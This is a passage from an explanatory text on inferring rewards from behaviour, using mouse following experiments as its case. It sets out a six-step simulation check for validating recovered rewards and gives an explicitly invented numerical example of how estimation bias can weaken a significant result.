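Changing a mouse's partner could separate the two explanations of following. Experimenters could pair a follower with a mouse that stays away from the reward zones, and give the follower time to learn that this partner never leads to a reward. A follower that values closeness for its own sake should keep returning to the partner, while one that followed only to get the reward should gradually stop.

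### A simulation check before the real data

When new experiments aren't possible, an analyst can still simulate agents with known rewards and test whether the method recovers them. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) first does this with data drawn from a known equilibrium of a game like Chicken, so that the data fit the assumption of equilibrium play. It then uses a traffic simulator in which vehicles move continuously and drivers behave partly at random.

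For a study of people or animals, the check could run as follows:

1. **Choose several true rewards.** Include the one the analyst expects and at least one that would overturn the conclusion. For the mice, that means a simulation in which leader and follower have the same reward, for being in a zone together.
2. **Match the real study.** Use the same arena, number of pairs, amount of recording and tracking error. Check that the simulated animals visit similar places and develop similar roles.
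3. **Run the complete analysis.** Use the same features, network and rule for choosing settings. Simulations can also help choose settings, as when Shuvaev and colleagues set the strength of their regularisation, but the final test needs new ones.
4. **Measure the error in the reported quantity.** If the study will report how much followers value closeness, a correlation over the whole reward isn't enough. Score visited and rarely visited states separately.
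5. **Break the assumptions.** Give some agents mistaken beliefs about their partners, or rewards that the chosen features can't express. In the simulated test by Tian and colleagues in 2020, a method with the wrong model of behaviour recovered rewards much less accurately. Simulations that obey every assumption will usually make the error look too small.
6. **Report the real result with this error.** Give the range across simulations, including those that broke the assumptions.

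*MA-UITD* tests its method on simulated games with known rewards, but the tasks and reward inputs differ from those in the mouse experiment, so the correlations from the games don't measure the error in the mouse result.

A matched simulation could change the conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose that among the real mice, followers appear to value closeness more than leaders do, by 0.30, and a t-test against zero gives P = 0.026. The analyst then repeatedly simulates five pairs in which leader and follower have the same reward, and the method still estimates that followers value closeness more, by 0.20 on average with a standard deviation of 0.08. The difference in the real mice is only 1.25 standard deviations above the simulated average.
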